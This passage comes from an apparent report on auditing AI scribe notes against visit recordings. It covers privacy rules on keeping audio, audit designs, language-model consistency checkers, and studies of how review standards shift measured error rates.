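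A separate federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, covers the records of federally assisted programmes that treat substance use disorders. It usually doesn't apply to a family doctor who asks about drinking, but it does apply to an addiction clinic in the same building if it receives federal assistance. Since the regulation was revised in 2024, patients have been able to consent once to all future use of their records for treatment, payment and operations. Nobody may use these records against a patient in legal proceedings without the patient's consent or a court order. An auditor should therefore find out which of a health system's clinics are covered by Part 2 before drawing a sample.

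Health systems may add their own rules. UW Medicine, in Seattle, limits its staff to the minimum necessary information and applies stricter standards to records about drug and alcohol treatment, mental health, HIV, sexually transmitted diseases and sexual assault. Staff generally need the patient's authorisation or a court order to use these records for anything other than treatment, payment or operations.

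### The United Kingdom, European Union and Australia

Under Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK retained in its own version, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not use it in ways incompatible with them. It must also limit the data to what is necessary and keep it in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires. The last rule counts against keeping every recording in case someone wants to audit it. A stated plan to keep 200 recordings for six months is easier to justify.

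Health data needs a further legal basis, and the management of health services can provide one. So the clinic may not have to rely on consent under data-protection law, though it still has to tell patients about the audit and respect medical confidentiality. Patients' right of access under the GDPR is broader than in the United States in that it covers personal data in general, with some exemptions. A clinic therefore can't refuse a request merely because it keeps the recording outside the medical record. NHS England's guidance on ambient scribing, published in 2025, expects organisations to complete a data protection impact assessment, which is the natural place to describe an audit.

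In Australia, the federal privacy principles allow a clinic to use health information for a secondary purpose if that purpose is directly related to the original one and the patient would reasonably expect the use. Checking the accuracy of a note probably qualifies, particularly if the clinic has told the patient about it. The clinic must take reasonable steps to destroy or de-identify information it no longer needs, unless another law requires the clinic to keep it. Recording law differs between the states and territories, and Ahpra, the national regulator of health practitioners, warns in its guidance that recording a consultation without consent may be a crime.

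### Whether clinics should keep recordings

Those who favour keeping recordings argue that the note is only one party's account. In *Do patients have a right to AI recordings?*, Prasad compares the audio to the scan behind a radiologist's report, which patients can already obtain, and sees no reason why the doctor's note should be better evidence of malpractice than the recording. Gerke and Simon warn that if a clinic destroys the audio before anyone has validated the transcript, physicians have only their memories with which to find errors, and false statements can stay in the record. A recording can also be the best defence for a clinician who advised a patient to stop smoking but forgot to write it down.

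One reason to delete recordings is that a clinic with a larger archive could owe more if it were stolen. If a California court awarded $1,000 per patient for negligent release, the clinic would owe $100 million for an archive covering 100,000 patients, but $200,000 for one covering 200. People may also want to use the recordings for other purposes. HIPAA's definition of payment includes an insurer's review of the "justification of charges", so insurers might want to listen, and clinicians may fear that managers will too. Patients may hold back questions, such as one about cannabis.

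Supporters of retention can point out that clinics already store and protect notes about the same diagnoses and drug use, but a recording also contains the patient's voice, remarks that the note would leave out, and whatever her relatives said. Medicine managed without recordings for a long time, as supporters of deletion can point out, but the older studies found many false entries in that period, and nobody could correct them from the notes alone.

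An auditor can estimate how often notes are false from a few hundred visits, so she needs only a small sample and enough time to listen to it. The case for keeping every recording depends instead on malpractice claims and patients' own requests, because nobody knows in advance which visits will matter for them. There is little evidence yet on whether those uses would do patients more good than harm. Prasad expects patients to win access to recordings eventually and wants randomised trials of recording. He also predicts that more companies will discard audio to avoid patients' requests. If he is right, stronger access rights could leave auditors with fewer recordings.

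### Four ways to organise the audit

The simplest design is to finish the audit before the recordings disappear. With deletion after 30 days, a clinic could work to this timetable:

| Days after the visit | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 1–7 | The clinician signs the note, and the auditor draws the sample and contacts patients if she plans to survey them |
| 8–14 | One reviewer listens and reaches verdicts |
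| 15–21 | A colleague listens without seeing them |
| 22–28 | The reviewers settle disagreements, and clinicians respond |
| 30 | The system deletes the audio |

If two reviewers each listen to the same 200 visits of 20 minutes, they need about 133 hours in total, so the clinic may have to spread the sample over several months. The timetable also fails if clinicians sign their notes late. The main drawback of deleting the audio is that reviewers can't then apply a new rule for doubtful cases to visits they have already coded, or test a better consistency checker on them.

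A clinic can delete most of its recordings and still recheck its error rate if it keeps a random sample. The auditor selects visits by chance, before anyone has read the notes or heard the audio, and exempts their recordings from deletion until a fixed date. The sample is much less useful when a patient complains about a particular visit. If the clinic keeps 1% of its recordings, there is a 99% chance that the recording of that visit no longer exists. Someone also has to make sure that staff don't add suspicious cases to the sample, which would inflate the measured error rate.

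A clinic can go further and keep only the verdicts with short excerpts. Ten seconds of the clinician postponing the PHQ-9 are enough to contradict a note that reads "PHQ-9 completed today", but no excerpt can support a verdict of "no support found" by showing that smoking advice was absent from the whole visit. The auditor can save the length of the recording, the times at which anyone mentioned smoking, and both reviewers' independent verdicts, but a clinician who disputes the finding will have no full recording to check them against. Excerpts also remain identifiable, and without the surrounding talk a joke may sound like a refusal to treat.

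The clinic can also have its reviewers work inside the vendor's system and export nothing. This leaves fewer copies to lose, and access logs can show who opened which visit. However, the clinic then depends on the vendor for its evidence. The vendor has an interest in how its scribe performs, and it may not let the clinic run another company's checker on the transcripts. If the contract ends and the vendor destroys the data, nobody can repeat the audit.

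| Design | What the clinic still has a year later | What it can no longer do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit within the deletion window | Verdicts and the signed notes | Recode old cases, test a new checker on them, or settle a late dispute |
| Keep a random sample | Full audio for a small share of visits | Investigate a complaint about nearly any particular visit |
| Keep verdicts and excerpts | Proof of contradictions | Recheck "no support found", or find errors that the reviewers missed |
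| Review inside the vendor's system | Whatever the contract preserves | Repeat the audit after changing vendors, or use tools the vendor doesn't allow |

A clinic can audit recordings within the retention window and, with patients' consent, keep a small random sample. The sample would let it correct its rules later without storing everyone's visits. The clinic should set the sample's deletion date in advance and allow enough time for clinicians to challenge the results.

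## Checking notes against transcripts with a language model

Reviewers can listen to only a small share of visits before the clinic deletes the audio. A consistency checker, usually a language model, compares the note with the transcript and reports mismatches. It can cover far more visits, and reviewers can then listen where it finds a problem. It is also cheap. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that several checkers cost between 0.4 and 45 US cents per note.

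Because the checker works from the transcript, a person should settle doubtful cases from the audio.

### The steps

1. Apply fixed rules to the visit's data, such as its type and length.
2. Split the signed note into single statements.
3. Keep the statements that document a service on the audit's list. Attach to each one the yes-or-no question and the minimum that the auditor wrote beforehand.
4. Find the passages of the transcript that might answer the question.
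5. Ask the model for one of the four verdicts, with a verbatim quotation, its line number and the speaker.
6. Use an ordinary program to confirm that the quotation is in the transcript.
7. Send every unsupported statement and every failed quotation to a person, along with a random sample of the other cases.

Splitting sentences into single claims matters because a sentence such as "Counselled on smoking and alcohol" can be half true. Reviewers also agree with each other more often about single claims. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), clinicians judged whether patients' records supported the text of summaries. When a language model had written the text, they agreed on 88.5% of single claims and 84.7% of whole sentences. When a person had written it, they agreed on 73.3% of claims and 66.6% of sentences. Signed notes mix model-written and clinician-written text, so reviewers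 may well disagree more about the sentences that the clinician added.

In the fourth step, a plain word search for "smoking" would miss "the cigarettes", so retrieval software usually compares meanings. It converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. But if the software misses the passage with the advice, the model will report no support for advice that is in the transcript. A 20-minute visit comes to roughly 3,000 words, which a current model can process in full. The checker should therefore use retrieval to point the model to likely lines, and return "no support found" only after the model has processed the entire transcript.

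The quotation guards against invented evidence. Fox and colleagues required a verbatim quotation of at most 25 words for each fact that their software drew from a transcript, so that they could check support mechanically. The check in step 6 shows only that somebody spoke the words, which may not amount to the documented service. For a "no support found" result, the model has nothing to quote, but it can list the closest passages and explain why each falls short, which gives the reviewer somewhere to start.

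The auditor should not leave the choice between "no support found" and "cannot be settled" entirely to the model. The right choice depends on the service's capture rate, which the model can't determine from a single transcript. A simple solution is a table that gives the default verdict for each service when the transcript doesn't mention it.

Models may also choose the cautious answer too often. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, ten models rated transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews on 100 items, and 108 early-career clinicians rated the audiovisual recordings. On items that could be rated from the text, the models answered "not assessable" 19.4% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the clinicians. The clinicians tended instead to infer symptoms too readily. A checker with the models' tendency would label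 false statements "cannot be settled", which would exclude them from the unsupported rate.

That is one reason the last step includes a random sample. The other is that people who reviewed only the cases the checker flagged would never notice a false "supported" verdict.

### Rules that need no model

Some false statements conflict with data that the clinic already holds, and a few lines of ordinary code can find them.

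| What the program finds | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A telephone visit whose note has a hands-on examination finding | Contradicted, unless the schedule has an in-person visit that day |
| A complete recording that is shorter than the counselling time in the note | Time contradicted |
| A PHQ-9 score above 27, the maximum | Score contradicted |
| "PHQ-9 negative" in a clinic that screens only by tablet, with no saved form from the visit or the 14 days before it | No support found |
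| A gap in the recording long enough for the service | "No support found" not allowed; use "cannot be settled" |
| The same sentence, word for word, in many of a clinician's notes | No verdict, but mark as a possible template |

The first rule would have caught the telephone examinations that Fox and colleagues found in their census of three scribes. Rules like this give the same answer every time, and a clinician who disputes the result can see how the program reached it. But they handle language poorly. A program that looks for "chest" and "clear" will find "chest clear", but it may also flag "clear history of chest pain". A person should read each flagged sentence before counting it in the audit.

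*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a fuller version of the same idea. The method splits summaries written by a language model into propositions, compares each one logically with the patient's structured record, and labels it supported or not supported. Two clinicians judged 97 of 104 summaries clinically consistent, but that figure measures the summaries rather than the checker. The method suits drugs and test results, which have their own fields in the record. The only structured record of counselling is usually a code generated from the note itself, so checking the note against it would be circular.

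### One note from input to verdict

The following telephone visit is invented. The patient is 58 and has high blood pressure. The recording is complete and lasts 9 minutes 40 seconds.

| Line | Time | Invented transcript, with speakers described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 02:10 | The clinician asks, "Still on the cigarettes?" and the patient answers, "Down to five a day." |
| 14 | 02:20 | "Did the nurse talk to you about stopping?" the clinician asks. "She did, back in the spring." They go on to her tablets. |
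| 31 | 06:05 | The clinician tells her, "I'd cut right back on the wine, it's pushing your pressure up." |
| 38 | 07:50 | Asked whether she managed the mood form on the portal, she replies, "Last night." |

The signed note reads, "Lungs clear to auscultation. Counselled on quitting smoking. Advised to reduce alcohol. PHQ-9 negative." The program splits it into four statements. It uses the fixed rule to decide the first and sends the other three to the model with their questions and the transcript.

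| Statement | Question | Output | Evidence returned | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lungs clear to auscultation | None: fixed rule | Contradicted | Visit type: telephone | A person checks for another visit that day |
| Counselled on quitting smoking | During this visit, does a clinician advise her to stop using tobacco, or discuss with her how to stop? | No support found | Closest passages: line 12, a question about use; line 14, a question about earlier advice | A person listens to the recording |
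| Advised to reduce alcohol | During this visit, does a clinician advise her to drink less? | Supported | Line 31, clinician: "I'd cut right back on the wine" | None, unless drawn for the random sample |
| PHQ-9 negative | Does the recording contain all nine items with answers? | Cannot be settled | Line 38: she completed a form on the portal | A person opens the saved form |

The smoking statement is the one a checker is most likely to get wrong. Line 14 includes a clinician, the word "stopping" and a patient who says yes. A model could wrongly return "supported" and still quote the line accurately, and the program in step 6 would accept the quotation. The question includes the words "during this visit" to prevent that mistake.

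Line 31 could also fail if the software mislabelled the clinician as the patient. The sentence would then read as the patient's own plan to drink less, and the model might find no support for advice the clinician gave. The reviewer would discover the wrong label by listening to the recording.

### Why models miss omissions

Fox and colleagues tested LLM judges, which are language models that grade a note against the transcript. They wanted to know whether a judge that detects false statements also detects omissions.

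Researchers first needed notes with known errors. Public collections pair mock consultations with notes that clinicians wrote, and researchers usually treat those notes as correct. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 of these notes with their transcripts, and it found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57, a British collection, and 7.1 in ACI-Bench, an American one. Of the 1,030 British discrepancies, including minor ones, 574 were missing facts and 154 were unsupported statements. The model applied a strict standard and the British notes are brief by design, so the result doesn't mean that every clinician wrote a bad note. But a scribe that followed the transcript faithfully would lose marks for differing from the reference note.

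The researchers therefore built their answer key from the transcripts. A model listed each consultation's facts without seeing any note, and three further model checks screened the list for unsupported, trivial or leaked items. On consultations that the researchers had written, this method recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed. The researchers then corrected each clinician's note against the list to make a clean version, and made copies with a single error each. In 298 of the 500 resulting pairs, the copy lacked a fact, and in the other 202 it had something added or altered. Removing a fact was difficult because notes repeat information, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed verification.

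The eight judge designs combined three choices:

- whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note, or also that the note was complete
- whether it answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10
- whether the researchers asked it once or combined eight answers

The main measure was paired discrimination, which is how often the judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean twin, with ties counting half:

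paired discrimination = share of pairs with the flawed note lower + ½ × share of ties

Across the eight designs, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The best design on omissions scored the flawed note lower in 43% of pairs and tied in 41%, which gives about 0.63 when each tie counts as half. The weakest did no better than the 0.50 expected from guessing, even with the complete note available for comparison.

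A clinic has no error-free copy of a note for comparison, so it needs to know how often a checker given a single note flags one with an error and how often it flags one without.

| Checker | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support and completeness, score, eight answers | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, eight answers | 42.3% | 32.1% |
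| List the facts, check each one, flag if a critical fact is absent | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One request that lists the facts first, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first two rows show ordinary judges, neither of which is usable. The last two show methods that list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the model to examine. Asking "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" gives the model something to look up, which asking "Is anything missing?" does not.

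A further test, on a separate subset of pairs, measured how much each part of the change helped. A plain judge scored 0.570 on omissions. Giving it the list of facts, while still asking for one overall score, raised this to 0.634. Asking for a separate present-or-absent verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. The list therefore accounted for about 30% of the gain and the separate verdicts for the rest.

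The way the program combined those verdicts also affected how many omissions it caught. One missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. Clean notes had 95.3% of the facts present on average, and flawed notes had 92.9%. At the same rate of false alarms, flagging notes whose average fell below a threshold caught 7.6% of the omissions in this subset, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%.

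Even the better methods miss most omissions. When the main statement of a fact was missing but the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, the fact-by-fact method caught none of 57 cases and the single request caught 4. The results come mainly from one family of models. A second family had the same difficulty with omissions, though one of its ordinary judges caught about a fifth of them with few false alarms. The researchers work for a company that sells evaluation tools, and they designed the fact-by-fact method. One of them, a physician, reviewed ten notes on which that method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and agreed with the fact-by-fact method every time.

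### What carries over to a documented service

A service that is "documented, not done" counts as an addition in the benchmark, because the note has content that the transcript doesn't support. An audit of documented services therefore looks for additions, the type of error on which all eight designs did well. The auditor also doesn't have to work out what is missing from the note, because the checker searches the transcript for an act named in the note.

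The 79% to 94% figures describe pairs, but an auditor has only one note, so a checker should not be expected to catch that share of false services. The nearest single-note result comes from MEDEC, a set of clinical texts with errors that physicians had labelled. The best of the eight designs caught 51.3% of the flawed texts while flagging 10% of the correct ones. The judge in that test had no transcript, so it had to spot the error from the text alone. A checker with a transcript and a specific question should do better, although that is an inference.

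It is also an inference that unsupported counselling statements are as easy to detect as other additions. The benchmark added clinical statements in general and had no separate result for counselling or screening. An invented "counselled on quitting smoking" may be harder to catch than an invented drug dose, because it is expected in a smoker's note and a model may accept a passing remark about cigarettes as support.

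Separate verdicts probably keep their advantage here too, though again nobody has measured it in this direction. Fox and colleagues took facts from the transcript and looked for them in the note, whereas the auditor looks for the note's statements in the transcript, which is longer and more loosely worded. The reason for keeping verdicts separate applies more directly to the audit. A note with 30 true statements and one false PHQ-9 entry would get a high average score, which would hide the false entry the auditor is looking for.

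The results also suggest a way to look for services that were "done, not documented". Quality measures name the services in advance, so the auditor can check every transcript for specific services instead of searching for any omission. For example, the auditor can ask whether a clinician advised the patient to stop smoking, and then whether the note records the advice. The benchmark didn't test this approach for services, but the approach is more like the methods that worked than those that failed.

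A checker built to find omissions shouldn't also be used to find false statements. The fact-by-fact method scored only 0.661 on added or altered content, because an invented sentence doesn't reduce the number of true facts in the note. The single request didn't have this problem and scored 0.978.

When Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, false alarms rose from 2.7% to 22.4% for the fact-by-fact method and from 6.2% to 44.2% for the single request. Some of these false alarms may have been real omissions that the earlier review had missed. Because the rates can change this much between sets of notes, a clinic still has to set its own threshold using its own notes.

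### Agreement with clinicians

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, offer a way to set that threshold. Their system asks a small model, GPT-5-mini, five times whether the source supports a given sentence. "Supported" counts as 1, "partial" as 0.5 and "unsupported" as 0, and the system flags the sentence if the average is at or below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, they take documents with known errors and pick the lowest value that satisfies

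(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.15

where n is the number of documents and k is the number with at least one unsupported sentence that the system failed to flag. With 86 documents, k can be at most 12. The chance that a new document has an unflagged error is then at most 15% on average, provided that it comes from the same population as the first 86. A different clinic or specialty needs a new calibration.

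On ACI-Bench's visit transcripts, the system caught 87.5% of the unsupported sentences and flagged 3.7 sentences per note. Only 4.4% of sentences were unsupported, a little over one per note, so roughly one flag in four was correct. That many false flags is acceptable if a person reviews them, but an audit that counted every flag as an error would greatly overstate the error rate.

These figures treat the labels of a larger model, GPT-5, as correct. Bedi and colleagues also had two clinicians label 46 documents, and the system flagged 73 of the 83 sentences they marked as unsupported (88%). Only 15 of the documents were visit transcripts, and the researchers had also used most of the 46 to set the cut-off. The clinicians agreed almost perfectly with GPT-5 across all sentences, but less well on the rare unsupported ones, which are the ones an audit counts. *VeriFact* reports the same pattern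 between clinicians, who agreed on 65.8% to 88.7% of "supported" labels but only 30.8% to 50.7% of the others.

A clinic that wants to keep its transcripts on its own computers may have to accept a weaker checker. To meet the same 15% target on ACI-Bench, the small open model Qwen3.5-4B had to flag every sentence, while GPT-5-mini had to flag only 13.7% of them. An older kind of model, which tests whether one text implies another, had to flag 48.3%.

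Flags are useful only if people act on them. In a small trial with three clinicians and 75 reviews, Bedi and colleagues found that the clinicians edited flagged and unflagged unsupported sentences at similar rates. The clinicians had been asked to concentrate on missing content, so the result may understate how much they would respond to flags in an audit. An auditor can keep flags from being ignored by requiring a recorded decision on each one.

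Agreement also depends on what the checker accepts as support. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues at the documentation vendor Augnito compared two judges on notes from 100 transcripts. One accepted only explicit statements and flagged 35.2% of the notes' claims on average. The other, which had a medical knowledge base and accepted paraphrases and reasonable clinical inferences, flagged 9.1%. Human annotators flagged 10.4%.

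The close match between 9.1% and 10.4% is limited evidence of agreement, because two reviewers can flag the same share of claims without flagging the same ones. The more lenient rules, which accept inferences, would also be risky for checking documented services. A checker can reasonably infer a likely ulcer from burning pain and months of ibuprofen, but it shouldn't infer that a clinician gave smoking advice because the patient smokes. Even under the lenient rules, the judge had to reject any procedure or test that nobody mentioned. Auditors should apply the same rule to counselling and questionnaires, but accept them however they are worded in the transcript.

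### Models that detect counselling

Several research groups have used models to find counselling or related behaviour in transcripts. They have no note to check, but their task is close to the fifth step of the procedure.

*Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention* (Cardozo, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study in subject. It compares GPT-4.1 with trained human coders at identifying techniques such as open questions and affirmations in sessions that use motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons to change. Good agreement on techniques wouldn't guarantee good agreement on services, because a coder can usually recognise an open question from one utterance, whereas recognising a service such as "counselled on quitting" may depend on several minutes of talk.

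Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, used a format closer to an audit's list of questions. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and a physician independently scored 12 encounters between medical students and actors playing patients. The form had 55 items on history-taking and 19 on reasoning, planning and counselling. Because the study compared the models with only one physician, agreement shows only that a model scores as that physician does. A clinic should therefore compare its checker with verdicts settled between two reviewers.

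In *Developing an AI framework to automatically detect shared decision-making in patient-doctor conversations*, Ponce-Ponte (2025) trained models on 157 recorded conversations about blood thinners to score how well each reply fitted what came before. Ponce-Ponte also tested whether the scores were associated with ratings on OPTION-12, a measure of shared decision-making. These scores can't confirm that a particular discussion took place.

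Text may also lose some of what a human reviewer relies on. Dhillon, Lee and Hu (2026), in *Evaluating the Pediatric Behavior Guidance of Students Based on Actual Clinical Transcripts*, tested this by scoring 40 dental visits with children both from video and from the transcript alone. An auditor can make the same comparison with audio by having one reviewer code a few visits from the transcript and another code them from the recording. Any difference comes from the transcript or the reviewers, not the language model.

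None of these studies gives an accuracy figure that a clinic could adopt for its own documented services, so each clinic has to test its checker on visits that its reviewers have already coded. The test needs enough unsupported services to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers find 30 unsupported services and the checker catches 27, the catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%.

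The test visits must also be new to the checker. Modenesi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting is not enough*, compared a model that had only instructions with a classifier trained on labelled examples, using 21 recordings of families discussing surgery for 19 children. They found several ways for the answers to leak into the test. Recordings of siblings could be divided between the training and test data, and the model's instructions could include labelled examples from a test patient. Separating the data by patient was not enough if the researchers had already prepared the examples. An auditor who adds passages from coded visits to improve her instructions runs the same risk. She should set aside the test patients, and any of their relatives in the sample, before choosing any examples.

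## How the reviewing standard changes the failure rate

A clinic that tests its checker on coded visits still has to decide how serious or how certain a mismatch must be to count as an error. This review standard can change the share of notes with an error from about a quarter to nearly all. The best evidence comes from *One note in three*, in which Fox and colleagues counted the errors of three commercial scribes in August 2026 and then reviewed a sample of the same candidate errors under a different instruction.

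### A census of three scribes

The scribes wrote notes on the same 142 consultations, none of which involved a real patient. PriMock57 supplied 57 British mock consultations and ACI-Bench 45 American ones. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of them they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. One scribe wrote two notes per consultation, which brought the total to 565.

The count had three stages.

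1. The language model Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for one known kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated how important each candidate was. The researchers dropped those it rated low, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, a model from another developer, each compared every remaining candidate with the full note and transcript. Their instruction was to reject a candidate if rejecting it was at all defensible. A third model settled the cases on which they differed, and 618 candidates survived.

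Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) had at least one verified error. That figure depends on which consultations the researchers chose: the share was 43.4% for the PriMock57 notes, 28.3% for ACI-Bench and 17% for consultations the researchers wrote themselves. It also includes names, sexes and dates that the scribes invented because they had no patient record. Without those, the rate falls to 24.8%. The census has no clinician-written notes on the same consultations, so it can't show whether scribes make more errors than clinicians.

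Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the models had verified. A physician among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 verified findings (confidence interval 77% to 99%), and an independent clinician upheld all 12 verified findings in a separate sample (76% to 100%). This suggests few false alarms, but the samples are small. They also included 13 candidates that the models had rated important and then rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors.

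The two clinicians together accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. Either nearly all of these were real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish these explanations. A better test would include invented errors that a careful clinician ought to reject.

### Care that the notes reported and nobody gave

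Four groups of findings concern care that a note reports as having happened.

| What the note reports | Findings | Consultations | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An examination during a telephone visit | 42 | 10 | The patient describes a rash, and the note has it as an examination finding |
| A planned test as already done | 32 | 11 | The patient still has to book an ECG with reception, but the note has it as performed that day |
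| Counselling nobody gave, or a "no" to a question nobody asked | 20 | 8 | The clinician asks whether an earlier doctor explained the risks of aspirin, and the note has the advice as given |
| A withdrawn treatment as delivered | 11 | 1 | The clinician proposes a thumb splint and at once replaces it with a wrist brace, but the note has the splint as applied |

Together these make up 105 of the 618 findings, or 17%. In all four examples, the patient or clinician mentioned the subject of the false sentence, so a reviewer who accepts any mention as support would pass all four.

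The third group is closest to this audit's subject, but it mixes counselling with symptoms that the patient supposedly denied, so fewer than 20 findings are about counselling alone.

These figures are counts of findings, and several findings can come from the same error. The model searched each note twelve times and the researchers didn't merge the results, so an error found in two searches counts twice. They estimate that the 11 splint findings, for example, come from about two distinct errors. The estimate for the whole census depends on how findings are grouped. A model that grouped findings by whether one correction would fix them arrived at about 265 distinct errors, while grouping by the similarity of their descriptions gave between 352 and 529.

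The figures aren't rates either, because nobody counted the true statements of the same kind. Twenty false statements about counselling would be alarming among 100 statements but unremarkable among 5,000. An audit of documented services avoids this problem by listing every documented service and then checking each one.

### The same candidates under two instructions

To measure how much the review standard contributed, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 re-review 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 candidate errors. They changed only the instruction and kept the model, its settings, the notes and the transcripts the same.

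The original, strict instruction told the model to reject a candidate error if it could defend doing so or was in doubt. The lenient one told it to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. "Strict" here means requiring strong grounds before calling something an error, so the model reports fewer errors under the strict instruction.

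Suppose a note includes "counselled on quitting smoking", but the recording contains only the remark "Well, the cigarettes won't be helping that cough." Under the strict instruction this is not an error, because a reviewer could defend reading the remark as advice. Under the lenient instruction it probably is an error, because a colleague could reasonably want the note to read "smoking mentioned".

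| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction turned 902 rejections into errors, with no changes in the other direction. Adding a second model and a tiebreak mattered much less, moving the share by one percentage point. The choice of model also mattered, since GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction.

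The experiment doesn't establish which count is right, because no answer key exists for these notes. The 79% is a share of candidate errors that a model collected while trying to miss as little as possible, so it doesn't measure how often scribes err. The lenient result comes from one model that reviewed each candidate once.

The two instructions require different levels of certainty, and they also set different questions. The strict panel judges whether the candidate can be defended as correct, while the lenient reviewer judges whether someone would want it changed. The difference is clearest for text under the wrong heading, which may be entirely true and still worth moving. In the sample, the strict panel verified 4.3% of these candidates and the lenient reviewer verified 88.5%.

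The census offers only modest support for the idea that a narrower question, such as whether a service took place, leaves less room for the standard to affect the result. Under the strict instruction, the models verified a larger share of the errors that they could settle by comparing two pieces of text. In the full census, they verified 32.2% of the candidates about wrong doses or measurements, but only 8.0% of those about history written up as examination and 4.5% of those about plans or possibilities written as done or definite. Under the lenient instruction, every kind of error with at least 20 candidates in the sample reached 63% or more. Care that was planned but not delivered is therefore among the errors whose count depends most on the standard. Yes-or-no questions with a written minimum for each service should narrow the gap, but the researchers did not test them, and nobody has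 measured by how much they would narrow it.

The standard can also change which product looks worst. Under the strict instruction, the share of candidates verified was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, it was 1.2 times as high, and the two worse scribes swapped places. A health system that compares clinics or clinicians should check whether the ranking stays the same under a second standard before acting on it.

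### When reasonable inference counts as support

*Beyond Literal Summarization*, the study from the vendor Augnito, reports a change in the opposite direction. The share of flagged claims fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when a second judge accepted reasonable inference as well as explicit statements. The drop can't be attributed to the change of instruction alone, because the second judge also had a medical knowledge base and could look for support in every section of the extracted facts. This makes the experiment less controlled than the census.

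The second judge followed five steps. It stated the claim, looked for it in the facts drawn from the transcript, and accepted the claim if those facts contained it or an equivalent. Otherwise, it checked whether the claim was a reasonable inference or a standard summary, and accepted it if so. It could call the claim a hallucination only if both checks failed.

Many of the resulting corrections are hard to dispute. The first judge marked "lisinopril" as unsupported because the patient called the drug Zestril, its brand name. It also rejected "nausea without emesis", although the patient said he had nausea and no vomiting.

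Other decisions are riskier because they rely on what a good clinician would have done, which isn't evidence of what this clinician did. The second judge accepted "alert, in no acute distress", which nobody had said, because it is the usual summary for a patient who walks in with normal vital signs. It also accepted "consider GI referral if symptoms persist" because guidelines recommend a referral to a gastroenterologist in such cases, although the doctor hadn't mentioned one.

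### Clinicians disagree as well

Human reviewers' error counts vary too. Fox and colleagues describe two August 2026 preprints by Bergman and colleagues. In *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes*, a calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of a scribe's notes, while clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed real errors, or the automated reviewer may have flagged trivial ones.

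The other preprint, *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?*, makes it hard to choose between these explanations. Ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only fair (0.24 on Gwet's AC1, which has the same scale as kappa). A clinic's error rate could therefore change noticeably if it replaced one of the ten with another.

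The clinicians in the census were shown specific suspected errors and accepted nearly all of them as real, whereas Bergman's unaided clinicians had to notice errors for themselves. An audit is likely to find a higher failure rate if its reviewers see the checker's flag before they listen to the recording.

*Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022) provides an older example. Its evaluators found more than one incorrect statement and almost four omissions per clinician-written note. The researchers gave two of these notes to their lead clinician, who agreed with the evaluators about one and found nothing wrong with the other. Two notes are weak evidence, but one of the disputed words shows how reviewers can disagree. The clinician who wrote the note had described vomit as "bilious", possibly out of habit, though the patient never used the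 word. The reviewing standard determines whether that counts as a false statement or a doctor's ordinary vocabulary.

Most of these researchers have a commercial interest in the answer. Augnito sells documentation software and argues for the standard that gives the lower rate. Bergman and every co-author on the comparison of notes work for the vendor whose scribe they tested. Fox and his co-authors build evaluation tools, so they stand to gain if buyers conclude that error rates need closer study. They published their instructions and verdicts for others to check, but not the scribes' notes or the products' names.

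### The Ontario tests

A government purchasing exercise shows how much a failure rate can change when only the counting method changes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, had approved 20 scribe vendors. The agency gave each vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals evaluated the resulting notes.

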